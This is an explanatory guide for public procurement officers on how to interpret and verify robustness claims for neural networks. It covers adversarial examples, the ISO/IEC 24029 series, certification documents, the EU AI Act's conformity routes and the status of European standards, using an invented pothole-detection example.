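# How public buyers can verify robustness certificates for neural networks

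## What does a supplier claim when it calls a neural network robust?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines it as a network in which weighted links connect simple processing elements. Each element applies a non-linear function to the values it receives and passes on the result. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by running the network on examples with known answers, often many thousands, and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the errors. The developer then measures accuracy on test data, which are examples not used in training. The weights usually stay fixed after that, and the network is then a mathematical function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers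 that represent an answer.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep its level of performance when its inputs or conditions change. ISO/IEC's wording is "under any circumstances", which no real system could satisfy, so a usable claim has to be narrower. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) frames the missing details as two questions, "robustness of what" (which measure of performance has to hold steady) and "robustness to what" (which changes the system has to withstand).

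In this running example, which is invented, a city mounts cameras on its refuse lorries and wants a network to sort the road photographs into "defect" and "no defect", so that repair crews visit only streets with a likely pothole or crack. One supplier offers a network with 96% accuracy on test photographs and calls it "certified robust". The city's purchasing office has to decide what, if anything, that description adds to the accuracy figure.

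### Why high accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is an average over a set of test photographs, and it does not measure how a network performs on slightly altered versions of them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could alter, more or less at will, the output of networks that did well on object recognition. Until then, the omission had long seemed harmless, since a tiny change to a picture does not change what the picture shows. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. The changes were not random, and many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including networks with a different number of layers or different training data. In the standard illustration, which the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also uses, a network classifies a photograph of a panda correctly but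 classifies it as a wombat once almost invisible noise is added.

Why would this happen to a network that is otherwise good? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave in a largely linear way. The argument is easiest to follow with a plain weighted sum. Suppose the score for "defect" is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

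where the x's are the colour values of the photograph and the w's are weights. Now move every colour value by a small amount e, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each term pushes the score the same way, so the total change is e times the sum of the weights' sizes. If the directions are random instead, most of the pushes cancel out. With n weights of equal size, the deliberate change moves the score about √n times as far as a typical random one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Real networks are not plain sums, so 388 is an illustration and not a measurement, but it does show how a network could shrug off random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

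Even networks trained to resist such changes can lose much of their accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks trained in this way. The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and the attack software could change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. One network classified 79.1% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 53.1% under attack.

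A buyer also can't tell from the accuracy figure which network will hold up better under attack. In the same data, one network scored higher than another on unaltered photographs (75.3% against 69.6%) but lower under attack (38.8% against 42.4%). According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard records accuracy on the standard test set and accuracy under attack separately for every model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. So the city should treat "96% accurate" and "certified robust" as separate claims, because making the network more robust may have made it less accurate.

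### Three claims under one word

"Robust" in a bid can mean that the network is stable under small perturbations, that it resists adversarial examples, or that its performance stays steady under distribution shift. A perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as noise, blur or a deliberate alteration. People often treat these claims as the same, but a network can satisfy one and fail another.

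Stability is the easiest to write down. Let x be one photograph, and let e be the largest change under consideration. The network is stable at x if

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ e:  class(x′) = class(x)

The claim is that every photograph within distance e of the original gets the same label as the original. The distance is a rule for turning the difference between two photographs into one number. NIST lists three common rules. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so many small changes add up. The third rule counts how many values differ, regardless of how much each one changes. The same e means something different under each rule, so a robustness claim in a bid has no definite meaning unless it gives both e and the rule.

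If we use the maximum distance and set e to 4 steps out of 255, each colour value can take up to nine levels. The number of possible alterations to a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels then has more than 143,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, so a claim about "every" alteration is much stronger than a claim about "every one we tried".

The formula covers only a single photograph. ISO/IEC's draft on formal methods, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), warns that a local guarantee of this kind does not extend to other samples in the dataset. The formula also doesn't require the network's answer to be correct, so a useless network that outputs "no defect" for every photograph would still count as stable. Nor does it cover every change that a road engineer would call small. Its limit of four steps out of 255 is about 1.6% of the brightness scale. The shadow of a parked van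 darkens part of the picture by far more than that, so it falls outside the set even though any person would still see the pothole. Suppliers can define other perturbations, such as rotating a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees (an example from the ISO/IEC draft), but the claim then covers only those perturbations.

Resistance to adversarial examples means resistance to an opponent who searches for the change that does the most damage. If the stability formula holds for a correctly classified photograph, the search must fail, because no change within distance e alters the classification. A supplier who has only added random noise to some photographs has shown very little about a deliberate search, for the reason illustrated by the weighted sum. Even a supplier who has run a real attack has shown only that this attack failed. One RobustBench network classified 48.4% of the photographs correctly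 under an attack called PGD and 42.4% under a collection of attacks called AutoAttack. The photographs and the limit on the change were the same, so the six-point difference comes only from the choice of attack. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that looked good against weak attacks and then broke under stronger ones.

An opponent also does not have to stay within distance e. NIST describes researchers who made a classifier misread road signs by putting visible black and white stickers on them.

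A contractor who has guaranteed a road surface for ten years might attack a pothole detector. But perhaps no one would, in which case the city could reasonably decide not to pay for robustness against attacks. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for arguing that an AI-based system is safe, allows that conclusion for a railway track detector if a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain approves the reasoning. However, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, treats adversarial examples as a sign of weaknesses in the model that matter beyond attacks. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask for the test result, but not to demand a high score.

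Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity" and uses "robustness" for other disturbances. Machine-learning researchers, however, often use "robustness" to mean resistance to deliberate attacks. A supplier's lawyer and engineer could therefore both sign a statement that a network is robust and mean different things by it.

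Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The formula doesn't apply here, because it needs an original photograph to compare with and there isn't one. For example, a photograph of a wet cobbled street in November shows a different place from a photograph of a dry asphalt road in July, so it can't be treated as a slightly altered version of it.

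ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), gives the example of a speech recognition system built for the German spoken in Germany. The system may perform differently on Austrian German, which is outside its domain of use, the set of inputs and conditions for which the developer intended it. Performance can also change when only the proportions of familiar inputs change. If a speech system performs differently on male and female voices, its overall performance will change with the mix of speakers.

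Suppose the network labels 98% of asphalt photographs correctly and 80% of cobblestone photographs. The supplier's test set was nine-tenths asphalt, so the bid reports an accuracy of 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80 = 96.2%. The old town is half cobblestone, so accuracy there is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 80 = 89%. The error rate nearly triples, from 3.8% to 11%, without any attack or noisy photographs, and the network might still satisfy the stability formula on every photograph.

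Real evaluations differ just as much. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers tested robustness with six kinds of adversarial attack. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams could fairly say they had tested robustness, but either team's result would be almost useless for answering the other's question.

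### What kind of evidence, and about what object

ISO/IEC sorts the methods for assessing robustness into three families. Statistical methods compute reproducible measures on specified datasets. For example, the supplier might add blur to 2,000 road photographs and report how far accuracy drops. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including those nobody has tried. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as when the lorries drive their rounds for a month and road inspectors review what the system flagged. Only a formal method can establish the "for every" in the stability formula. According to ISO/IEC (2023), statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. However, a month of driving might show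 the city how the network performs on cobblestones, which a proof about small pixel changes cannot do.

This evidence is often about something other than what the city receives. A model is the network, a function with fixed weights. The delivered system is the model together with its preprocessing, settings, software and hardware, as the buyer receives and runs it. In the road example, the camera compresses the picture, a program crops it and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, the model computes a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a word. The x in the stability formula is usually the 224 by 224 picture, not the street or the camera's file.

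Small changes made after the proof can matter. Suppose the supplier ran its proof with a threshold of 0.5, then lowered the threshold to 0.4 before delivery to miss fewer potholes. A photograph with a score of 0.43 would change from "no defect" to "defect" even though the weights stayed the same, and the proof would not cover the classifier the city received. The 2025 draft notes that fitting a network to a particular chip can also involve changing its numerical precision, which can affect its robustness.

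So what does "certified robust" commit the supplier to? Imagine that it rests on a proof for 500 test photographs, 460 of which keep their label when every colour value moves by at most one step out of 255. The supplier's own engineers ran the proof last year, on a workstation, for an earlier set of weights. The phrase would be a defensible description of that. It would be an equally defensible description of a six-month street trial that an independent laboratory ran on the finished product. Before the words can count for anything in the comparison of bids, the city needs answers to these questions:

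- Which property does the claim concern: stability, resistance to attack, or steady performance under distribution shift? If it is stability, what are the distance and the value of e?
- Which inputs does it cover? The 500 photographs may all show dry asphalt, and the 40 that failed may be the ones with potholes.
- Which version did the supplier test or prove something about, down to the weights, the preprocessing and the threshold?
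- On which hardware did it run, and is that the hardware in the lorries?
- Who checked? The supplier, a laboratory in the supplier's pay and an independent certification body can all issue a document with the word "certificate" at the top.

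## What do the ISO/IEC documents on robustness establish?

A supplier who cites a standards document for a neural network's robustness will probably cite ISO/IEC 24029, a three-part series titled *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1 is a technical report from 2021, Part 2 is an International Standard from 2023, and Part 3 is still a draft. All three cover how to assess robustness and don't specify how robust a product has to be. If a bidder cites the series, the city with the refuse lorries still has to find out how the bidder applied the method and what the results were.

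### Part 1: background without requirements

A product conforms to a document by meeting its requirements, but a technical report can't contain any. The *ISO/IEC Directives*, the rules of procedure for ISO/IEC committees, describe a technical report as "entirely informative in nature containing no requirements, recommendations or permissions" (ISO/IEC, 2026). Part 1 was published five years before this edition of the rules, but it fits the description. Its scope is background on existing methods, and it lists no normative references, which are other documents that a user would also have to follow (ISO/IEC, 2021). It also defines verification as confirmation that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". If a supplier writes that a product "conforms to TR 24029-1", the claim therefore contains nothing that an inspector could test on the product.

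A technical report is also easier to approve. It needs only a simple majority of the committee's voting members, while an International Standard needs a two-thirds majority, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

Part 1 is a technical report, as the "TR" in its number indicates, though its ISO/IEC catalogue page could mislead a purchasing officer. The page labels it "Technical Report" but gives its status as "International Standard published", apparently because that is the fixed wording for the last stage of any project. The European standards bodies adopted the text in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which is also a technical report and not one of the harmonised standards that have a legal function under EU law.

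Part 1 is still useful as a description of an orderly assessment, which has six steps: the developer states the robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the system met the goals. The planning step produces a testing protocol, which records the rationale, design, methods and record-keeping of the tests, much like the plan for a clinical investigation. A supplier who followed these steps has such a protocol and can give it to the buyer.

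After a failed test, the developer in this workflow goes back to an earlier step and may add goals, re-plan the tests or change the metrics. There can be good reasons for this, for instance if the first metric counted the wrong kind of error. But a buyer who sees only the final "objective achieved" cannot tell whether it followed, for example, four failures and a change of metric.

ISO/IEC also describes the robustness of neural networks as an open area of research and notes that current methods do not assess robustness as a whole. Each method gives a partial indicator, and the assessor has to combine the indicators.

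### Part 2: proofs about a stated domain

Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) contains both requirements, which ISO documents mark with "shall", and recommendations, marked with "should", for how developers select, apply and manage formal methods. The procedure starts with a mathematical model that captures every possible behaviour of the system. The developer then writes the requirement for the system as a mathematical statement and uses a formal method to try to determine whether the model meets it.

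Any such statement covers a set of inputs, called its domain. ISO/IEC requires the domain to have clearly defined attributes. In its example of a system that captures faces, the attributes include a face of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of it visible. For the pothole network, they might be the road surface, the light, the lorry's speed and how much of the road parked cars may hide.

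ISO/IEC recommends but does not require that the domain be sufficient for the task and that the training data be representative. A supplier could define the domain as all 8-bit colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. That definition is clear, and ISO/IEC itself uses the set of all 8-bit pictures of a given size as an example of a bounded domain. But it contains no information about roads, and almost every picture in the domain is noise.

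ISO/IEC describes four properties that a developer can try to prove over a domain. One of them, stability, is the property in the formula for the altered photographs, and ISO/IEC recommends it for decisions such as classification. The developer can ask a closed question (does the label stay the same under any change of one step out of 255?) or an open one (what is the largest change under which the label stays the same?). Two networks can be compared accurately only if they do the same task and the developers try to prove the same objective over the same domain. If one bidder proved stability for changes of one step and another for changes of four, the city can't rank them by the number of photographs that passed.

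Sensitivity suits networks whose output is a number. Suppose a second network estimates the depth of a pothole in millimetres. Nobody expects exactly the same estimate when the light changes a little, but it shouldn't jump. With x the original photograph, f(x) the estimate, D the set of altered photographs and t the largest acceptable difference, one way to write this is

for every x′ in D:  |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t

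The developer has to define both D and t. The formula is a safer guide than the word "sensitivity". In the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC explained sensitivity as responding to informative changes in the input, but according to a note to the published definition, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output in response to them. This looks like a slip, but a bid that promises "low sensitivity" should still include the formula.

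Relevance concerns why a network produces an output. The developer ranks the inputs by their influence on the result and checks the ranking against what experts expect. In an example from ISO/IEC, the most relevant pixels for recognising a vehicle might be those on its wheels. For a pothole, they should be in and around the hole, not on the yellow paint sprayed beside it by a road crew. Whether a ranking is good enough is a matter of judgement, although its calculation may be rigorous. Two networks can have very different rankings that are both acceptable, so ISO/IEC recommends agreeing on a way to resolve disputes, such as a vote.

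The fourth property, reachability, applies when a network controls something over many steps. It concerns whether the system can reach a given set of states, such as two aircraft colliding. The developer needs a model of the surroundings as well as of the network, and the result depends on both. If the surroundings behave randomly, the result is a probability. Reachability is of little use for sorting photographs, but it would matter if the city bought a network to control its traffic lights.

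Whichever property the developer chooses, ISO/IEC distinguishes three results: a proof, a counterexample (a specific input that breaks the property) or an inconclusive result. The invented supplier proved stability for 460 of 500 photographs. The other 40 might be 12 counterexamples and 28 inconclusive results, or they might all be counterexamples. The supplier could report "460 of 500 proved" in both cases, but the share of photographs with a known failure would be 2.4% in the first and 8% in the second. An inconclusive result isn't necessarily a bad sign for the network, since ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with scale.

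### Part 3: a draft with detailed duties

The December 2025 draft of Part 3 carries a notice that it may not be referred to as an International Standard. ISO/IEC recorded the close of voting by national standards bodies (stage 40.60) on 28 April 2026, and its project page lists no later stage.

The next step depends on the vote. Under ISO/IEC rules, an approved draft without technical changes goes straight to publication. An approved draft with technical changes can go to a final six-week vote. If the draft failed, the committee can revise it, turn it into a technical specification or drop it. If there is a final vote, the maximum times add up to 40 weeks, which would put publication in early February 2027.

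Until then the wording can change, and a change can turn advice into a requirement. In the 2022 draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC wrote that a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes "to be of practical use", but changed "needs to be" to "shall be" in the published standard. The requirements below come from a draft, so a tender that relies on them should give the draft's date.

Before any testing, the supplier has to define and document the intended domain of use. ISO/IEC also requires a statement of whether the assessment concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. For the city, rain would be inside. Deep snow could be outside if the lorries stay in the depot when it falls. The supplier also has to document the risks to robustness, and the first step of the assessment is to specify the perturbations that the system should withstand. But ISO/IEC only recommends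 a formal description of their type, variability and intensity, so a supplier might be able to write just "rain", even though drizzle and a cloudburst are very different tests.

The supplier then has to measure the effect of each perturbation separately, whenever possible, and also test meaningful combinations. Testing combinations is valuable because rain and dusk might each lower the pothole network's accuracy by two points, while rain at dusk lowers it by nine because wet asphalt reflects the headlights. ISO/IEC also requires the supplier to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold. This would prevent an average dominated by asphalt from hiding poor results on cobblestones, provided that the supplier listed cobblestones as a part of the domain.

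The data for normal conditions must be representative of the domain of use, and the supplier must document and justify how it selected, generated or altered them. ISO/IEC is less strict about keeping test data separate from training data. Developers "should" take care, as far as is reasonably practical, that the two are independent in content. This is a weakness for a camera that travels down the same streets every week, because the supplier could train the network on a photograph of a pothole and test it on a photograph of the same pothole taken a week later.

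The draft has three main kinds of threshold. One limits the drop in performance between normal and abnormal conditions. Another limits the share of test cases that fail. For example, a tester might swap neighbouring letters in a text and count how often the output changes. The third, a critical probability, limits the estimated probability that the network violates the property. ISO/IEC requires the supplier to set each threshold before the assessment, and the system "shall be considered robust" if the measured value is lower. Two further families of measures, based on how well the data separate into classes and on the curvature of the network's output, have no such rule. ISO/IEC recommends using them only to compare networks, so a single score of this kind in a bid is weak evidence of robustness.

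A supplier that sets a threshold "ahead of the assessment" may still have seen some results first. If it sets no threshold at the start of the project, it has to set one during development, after considering the network's baseline performance. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because a threshold chosen without any baseline is a guess, but it makes it worth knowing when the threshold was set.

Some duties continue after testing. If the supplier adapts the network to particular hardware and changes its arithmetic, ISO/IEC recommends, but does not require, a statistical check that the thresholds still hold. A supplier who does this check must consider the changed arithmetic of each operation and any reordering of the calculations. Once the system is in operation, someone must collect data representative of actual use and test the network against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend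 on the risk. If the network continues to learn, these checks must cover both the old and the new data. In the road example, the new photographs come from the city's own lorries, so the supplier can't run these checks without the city's help.

### Two suppliers can follow the same procedure and both pass

The draft gives no values for these thresholds. Three suppliers could follow it exactly, define the same domain, use the same test photographs and measure how far accuracy drops in the rain. They would differ only in their networks and in the drop they decided beforehand to allow.

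| Supplier | Drop allowed | Accuracy when dry | Accuracy in rain | Drop measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 96% | 94.6% | 1.4 points | robust |
| B | 15 points | 96% | 83% | 13 points | robust |
| C | 2 points | 96% | 93.7% | 2.3 points | not robust |

A and B can both report that they met their threshold, yet on 10,000 photographs taken in the rain, A's network makes 540 errors and B's makes 1,700. C's network makes 630 errors but doesn't meet its threshold. A buyer who accepts only bids marked "robust" would keep B and reject C, although C's network makes far fewer errors in the rain.

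ISO/IEC requires B to justify its 15-point threshold by reference to the task, the domain, the specific use and context, existing knowledge and good practice. B might write that the lorries pass every street once a week, so a pothole missed in the rain can still be detected on a dry day. That argument isn't absurd, though a sceptical engineer could still reject it. But the draft sets no upper limit that the engineer could cite.

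Thresholds must depend on use, so no committee could choose one figure that made sense in every case. A network that misses a pothole for a week does less harm than one that misses a tumour. Even for a single task, the same drop in accuracy can mean very different things. A drop of two percentage points from 99.9% multiplies the errors by 21, while a drop from 70% to 68% raises them by about a fifteenth.

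It is also not unusual for a standard to supply only a method. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2025), a final draft, lists requirements for the object being assessed separately from methods such as tests. Someone still has to set the requirement. The supplier knows the network, but the city is better placed to do this because it knows how often lorries pass, how much it rains and what it pays out for damaged wheels. The draft does not prevent the city from setting the threshold itself and putting it in the tender.

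Buyers would be wise to set a minimum accuracy as well. A network that is right 70% of the time in dry weather and 69% in rain meets a two-point limit on the drop in accuracy, but it is still of little use.

The city should ask for the domain of use with its limits, and the list of perturbations with their intensities and combinations. For each threshold, it needs the value, the reasons and the date. It should ask where the test photographs came from and how the supplier kept them apart from the training data. It should also ask for the testing protocol and the results of earlier runs, including any failures that led to a new metric. For a proof under Part 2, it should instead ask for the exact statement, the domain, and the separate numbers of proofs, counterexamples and inconclusive results.

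If a supplier will provide only one of these, the city should take the measured results for each part of the domain, with and without each perturbation. It can then apply its own threshold to every bid, so it matters little whether A, B or C called its network robust.

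## Who can certify robustness, and what does each document prove?

If the city applies its own threshold to every bid, the comparison is only as reliable as the suppliers' figures. A bidder can support those figures with its own declaration, an in-house test report, a report from an accredited laboratory, a product certificate or a management-system certificate. For each document, the city needs to know who made the assessment and whether it covered the product itself.

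### The documents a bidder may attach

In a declaration, the supplier states on its own responsibility that a product meets certain requirements. This shows the city only that the supplier is willing to sign the statement. But a signed declaration that gives the version number and lists the requirements does make the supplier answerable for a specific claim, which the phrase "certified robust" in a brochure doesn't.

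An in-house test report adds measurements. The engineers who built a network often know best where it fails, so their tests can be harder than an outsider's. But they also chose the test photographs and knew which result the sales department wanted.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Each EU country has one accreditation body, which examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods and publishes the scope of its accreditation, a list of the tests it is competent to run. Suppose a laboratory is accredited to test how much vibration vehicle cameras can withstand, and a supplier pays it to measure the pothole network's accuracy as well. The accreditation would not cover the accuracy report, even if both reports used the same letterhead. A supplier's own laboratory can also be accredited, so accreditation doesn't prove separate ownership.

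Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory has to identify the item and the method in its report and state that the results relate only to the items tested. If it declares a pass, it also has to give its decision rule, which is how it accounted for measurement uncertainty. Suppose the city requires 90% accuracy in rain and the laboratory measures 90.6% on 1,000 photographs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88.8% to 92.4%. The network passes if the rule uses only the measured value, but fails if the rule requires the whole interval to lie above 90%.

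To issue a product certificate, a certification body evaluates the product against stated requirements. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for such bodies, requires that someone who took no part in the evaluation make the final decision. Many certification schemes also include later checks on the product. A certificate therefore offers more assurance than a test report, but it is only as useful as its requirements, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series sets no pass mark.

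General requirements for certifying AI products are still in preparation. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists unfinished work including ISO/IEC 42007 on conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, a series on testing AI, and a European framework, the draft standard prEN 18285. A body that certifies a neural network's robustness today therefore has to write its own requirements or accept the supplier's, so the city should ask to see them.

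An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, including who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. Auditors do not measure how well the pothole network works in the rain, so supplier B could hold this certificate while supplier A, whose network makes far fewer errors in the rain, does not.

The certificate has some value, because a management system makes a supplier less likely to lose track of which weights it installed in which lorry. The city can also ask whether the auditors work under ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. But the European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard.

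### The route through the AI Act

The Act's robustness duty applies only to high-risk systems. Under Article 15, providers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act gives no figures for these requirements. Article 15(2) leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage, and Nolte and colleagues wrote their analysis partly to inform that work. Article 13 is more useful to buyers because it requires the instructions for use to include the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system.

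It isn't obvious whether the pothole detector is high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A network that only decides where repair crews go first probably falls outside this category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for purposes such as service efficiency, but counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. The detector could meet that test, because a missed pothole can throw a cyclist off a bike.

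The supplier's marketing could affect whether the system counts as high-risk, because the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional materials. A brochure that promises fewer cycling accidents would make it harder to argue that the product only saves the crews time. If the system isn't high-risk, Article 15 does not apply, and the city has to rely on the contract for its robustness requirements.

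Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. A notified body is an independent organization that a member state has designated for this work. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are missing.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III: remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | The provider may do it if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
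| Other uses in Annex III, such as deciding on benefits, school places or job applications | The provider |
| Products and safety components under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body |

If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a notified body.

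For most high-risk systems in public services, the supplier does its own assessment. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking. The Act defines this marking as one "by which a provider indicates" that a system conforms, so on these systems it is the supplier's own statement and does not show that an outside inspector has examined the product.

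A notified body has access to the training and test data, can demand more tests, and must run tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If nothing else is sufficient, it can request access to the trained model. Each notified body's designation has a scope, defined by codes that the Omnibus introduced, such as AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification and AIH 0204 for systems that process images and video. A body designated only for structured data has no authority to assess a face recognition system under the Act.

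Some manufacturers of Annex I products may also assess their own products, but only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Self-assessment doesn't make such a product low-risk, and the Commission's draft guidelines explicitly reject the argument that it does, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

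The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but suppliers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the city buys an Annex III system in spring 2027 and its design stays the same, the supplier could wait more than three years before it has to comply. Early conformity is welcome, but the city should ask a supplier who offers "AI Act conformity" today which standard it assessed the system against.

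### Where the European standards stand

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a system that complies with the standard has a presumption of conformity with the law. According to the Commission, this means in practice that the burden shifts to the authorities to show that the system does not conform. A draft of the Commission's request to the standards bodies limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

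Only EN 18286, a standard on quality management, had reached this point by late October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The European standards bodies approved it in June 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, on the provider's quality management system. Following EN 18286, even perfectly, does not give a supplier a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

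Even careful organisations can overstate a standard's legal effect. In July 2026 BSI, the British standards body, promoted EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The claim was premature, because the Commission did not cite the standard until three months later. It was also too broad, because the standard covers quality management and the Act covers much more.

A separate standard for robustness is in preparation, but the numbering has changed, so "Part 2" covers different topics in older and newer documents. The European committee originally planned a trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, in two parts. An earlier overview from Portail Qualité lists logging, transparency and human oversight under Part 1, and accuracy and robustness under Part 2. National comments on this Part 2 closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's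 *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). The committee then split the series. Logging stayed in Part 1, which went out for public comment in May, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Transparency became Part 2 and human oversight became Part 3.

Robustness is now Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* listed by DIN, the German standards body. The project entry gives the planned number EN 18229-5, the work item JT021059 and a start date of 4 August 2026. As of 22 August, it listed no draft. DIN registered accuracy as Part 4 on the same day as robustness.

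A bid that cites "prEN 18229-2" for robustness refers either to an abandoned draft or to a document about transparency. This could be an innocent mistake. DIN's page for the new Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency. The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA also names prEN 18229-2 as the coming reference in its robustness guide, which is non-binding help until the standards exist.

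Resistance to adversarial examples is in a separate document, the cybersecurity draft prEN 18282, so a future certificate under the robustness part may not cover deliberate attacks at all. DIN's entry for the draft, *Artificial intelligence*, names adversarial examples explicitly. According to DIN, which sells the draft from €149.80, the German public comment period ended on 15 July 2026.

Buyers could rely on Part 5 from the last quarter of 2026 if the current target is met. The standards bodies missed the Commission's original deadline for the AI standards, April 2025, and the extended one, August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes their October 2025 decision to speed up the work. If the public comment stage goes well, they can now skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The first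 edition may therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

Part 5 had no draft four months before the end of 2026, so it will almost certainly miss the target. EN 18286 took about a year from public comment to citation. At the same pace, Part 5 would have to go out for comment around the end of 2026 to have legal effect when the Annex III duties begin in December 2027, which is possible but tight. If Part 5 comes later, and the Commission adopts no common specification in the meantime, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body.

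The buyer may also have trouble finding out why the standard was written the way it was. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Part 5 is also unlikely to settle how robust a pothole detector has to be, because the planned standards apply to all sectors. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the relevant perturbations depend on the use case, the data and the model, and that the standards don't yet offer the range of technical options the Commission requested. They propose adding layers of standards for particular contexts, which seems sensible, but those standards don't exist yet either.

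### A narrow property that laboratories already test

Accredited testing does work for some properties of AI systems. Suppose the city also wants residents to apply for parking permits online and prove their identity with a phone camera. A fraudster could hold up a printed photograph of someone else, play a video on a second phone or wear a silicone mask. Specialists call these tricks presentation attacks, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test a system's ability to detect them. In the United States, for example, the laboratory iBeta is accredited by a NIST programme to run these tests.

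The tester builds a set of fakes, groups them by type and presents each type to the system many times. Real people also use the system. The two main results are

attack error rate for one type = fakes of that type accepted as real ÷ fakes of that type presented

genuine error rate = real people rejected as fakes ÷ real people presented

Both are necessary, since a system that rejects everybody has an attack error rate of zero. The error rate should also be calculated for each type of fake, because a fraudster who has read the report will choose the type that the system accepts most often. Suppose a laboratory presents ten types of fake 300 times each, and the system accepts 12 silicone masks and nothing else. The overall error rate is 12 out of 3,000, or 0.4%, but the rate for masks is 12 out of 300, or 4%.

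Even a clean result has a margin. If the system accepts none of 300 masks, the true acceptance rate p could still be as high as the value for which

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is generous if the laboratory used the same three masks a hundred times each.

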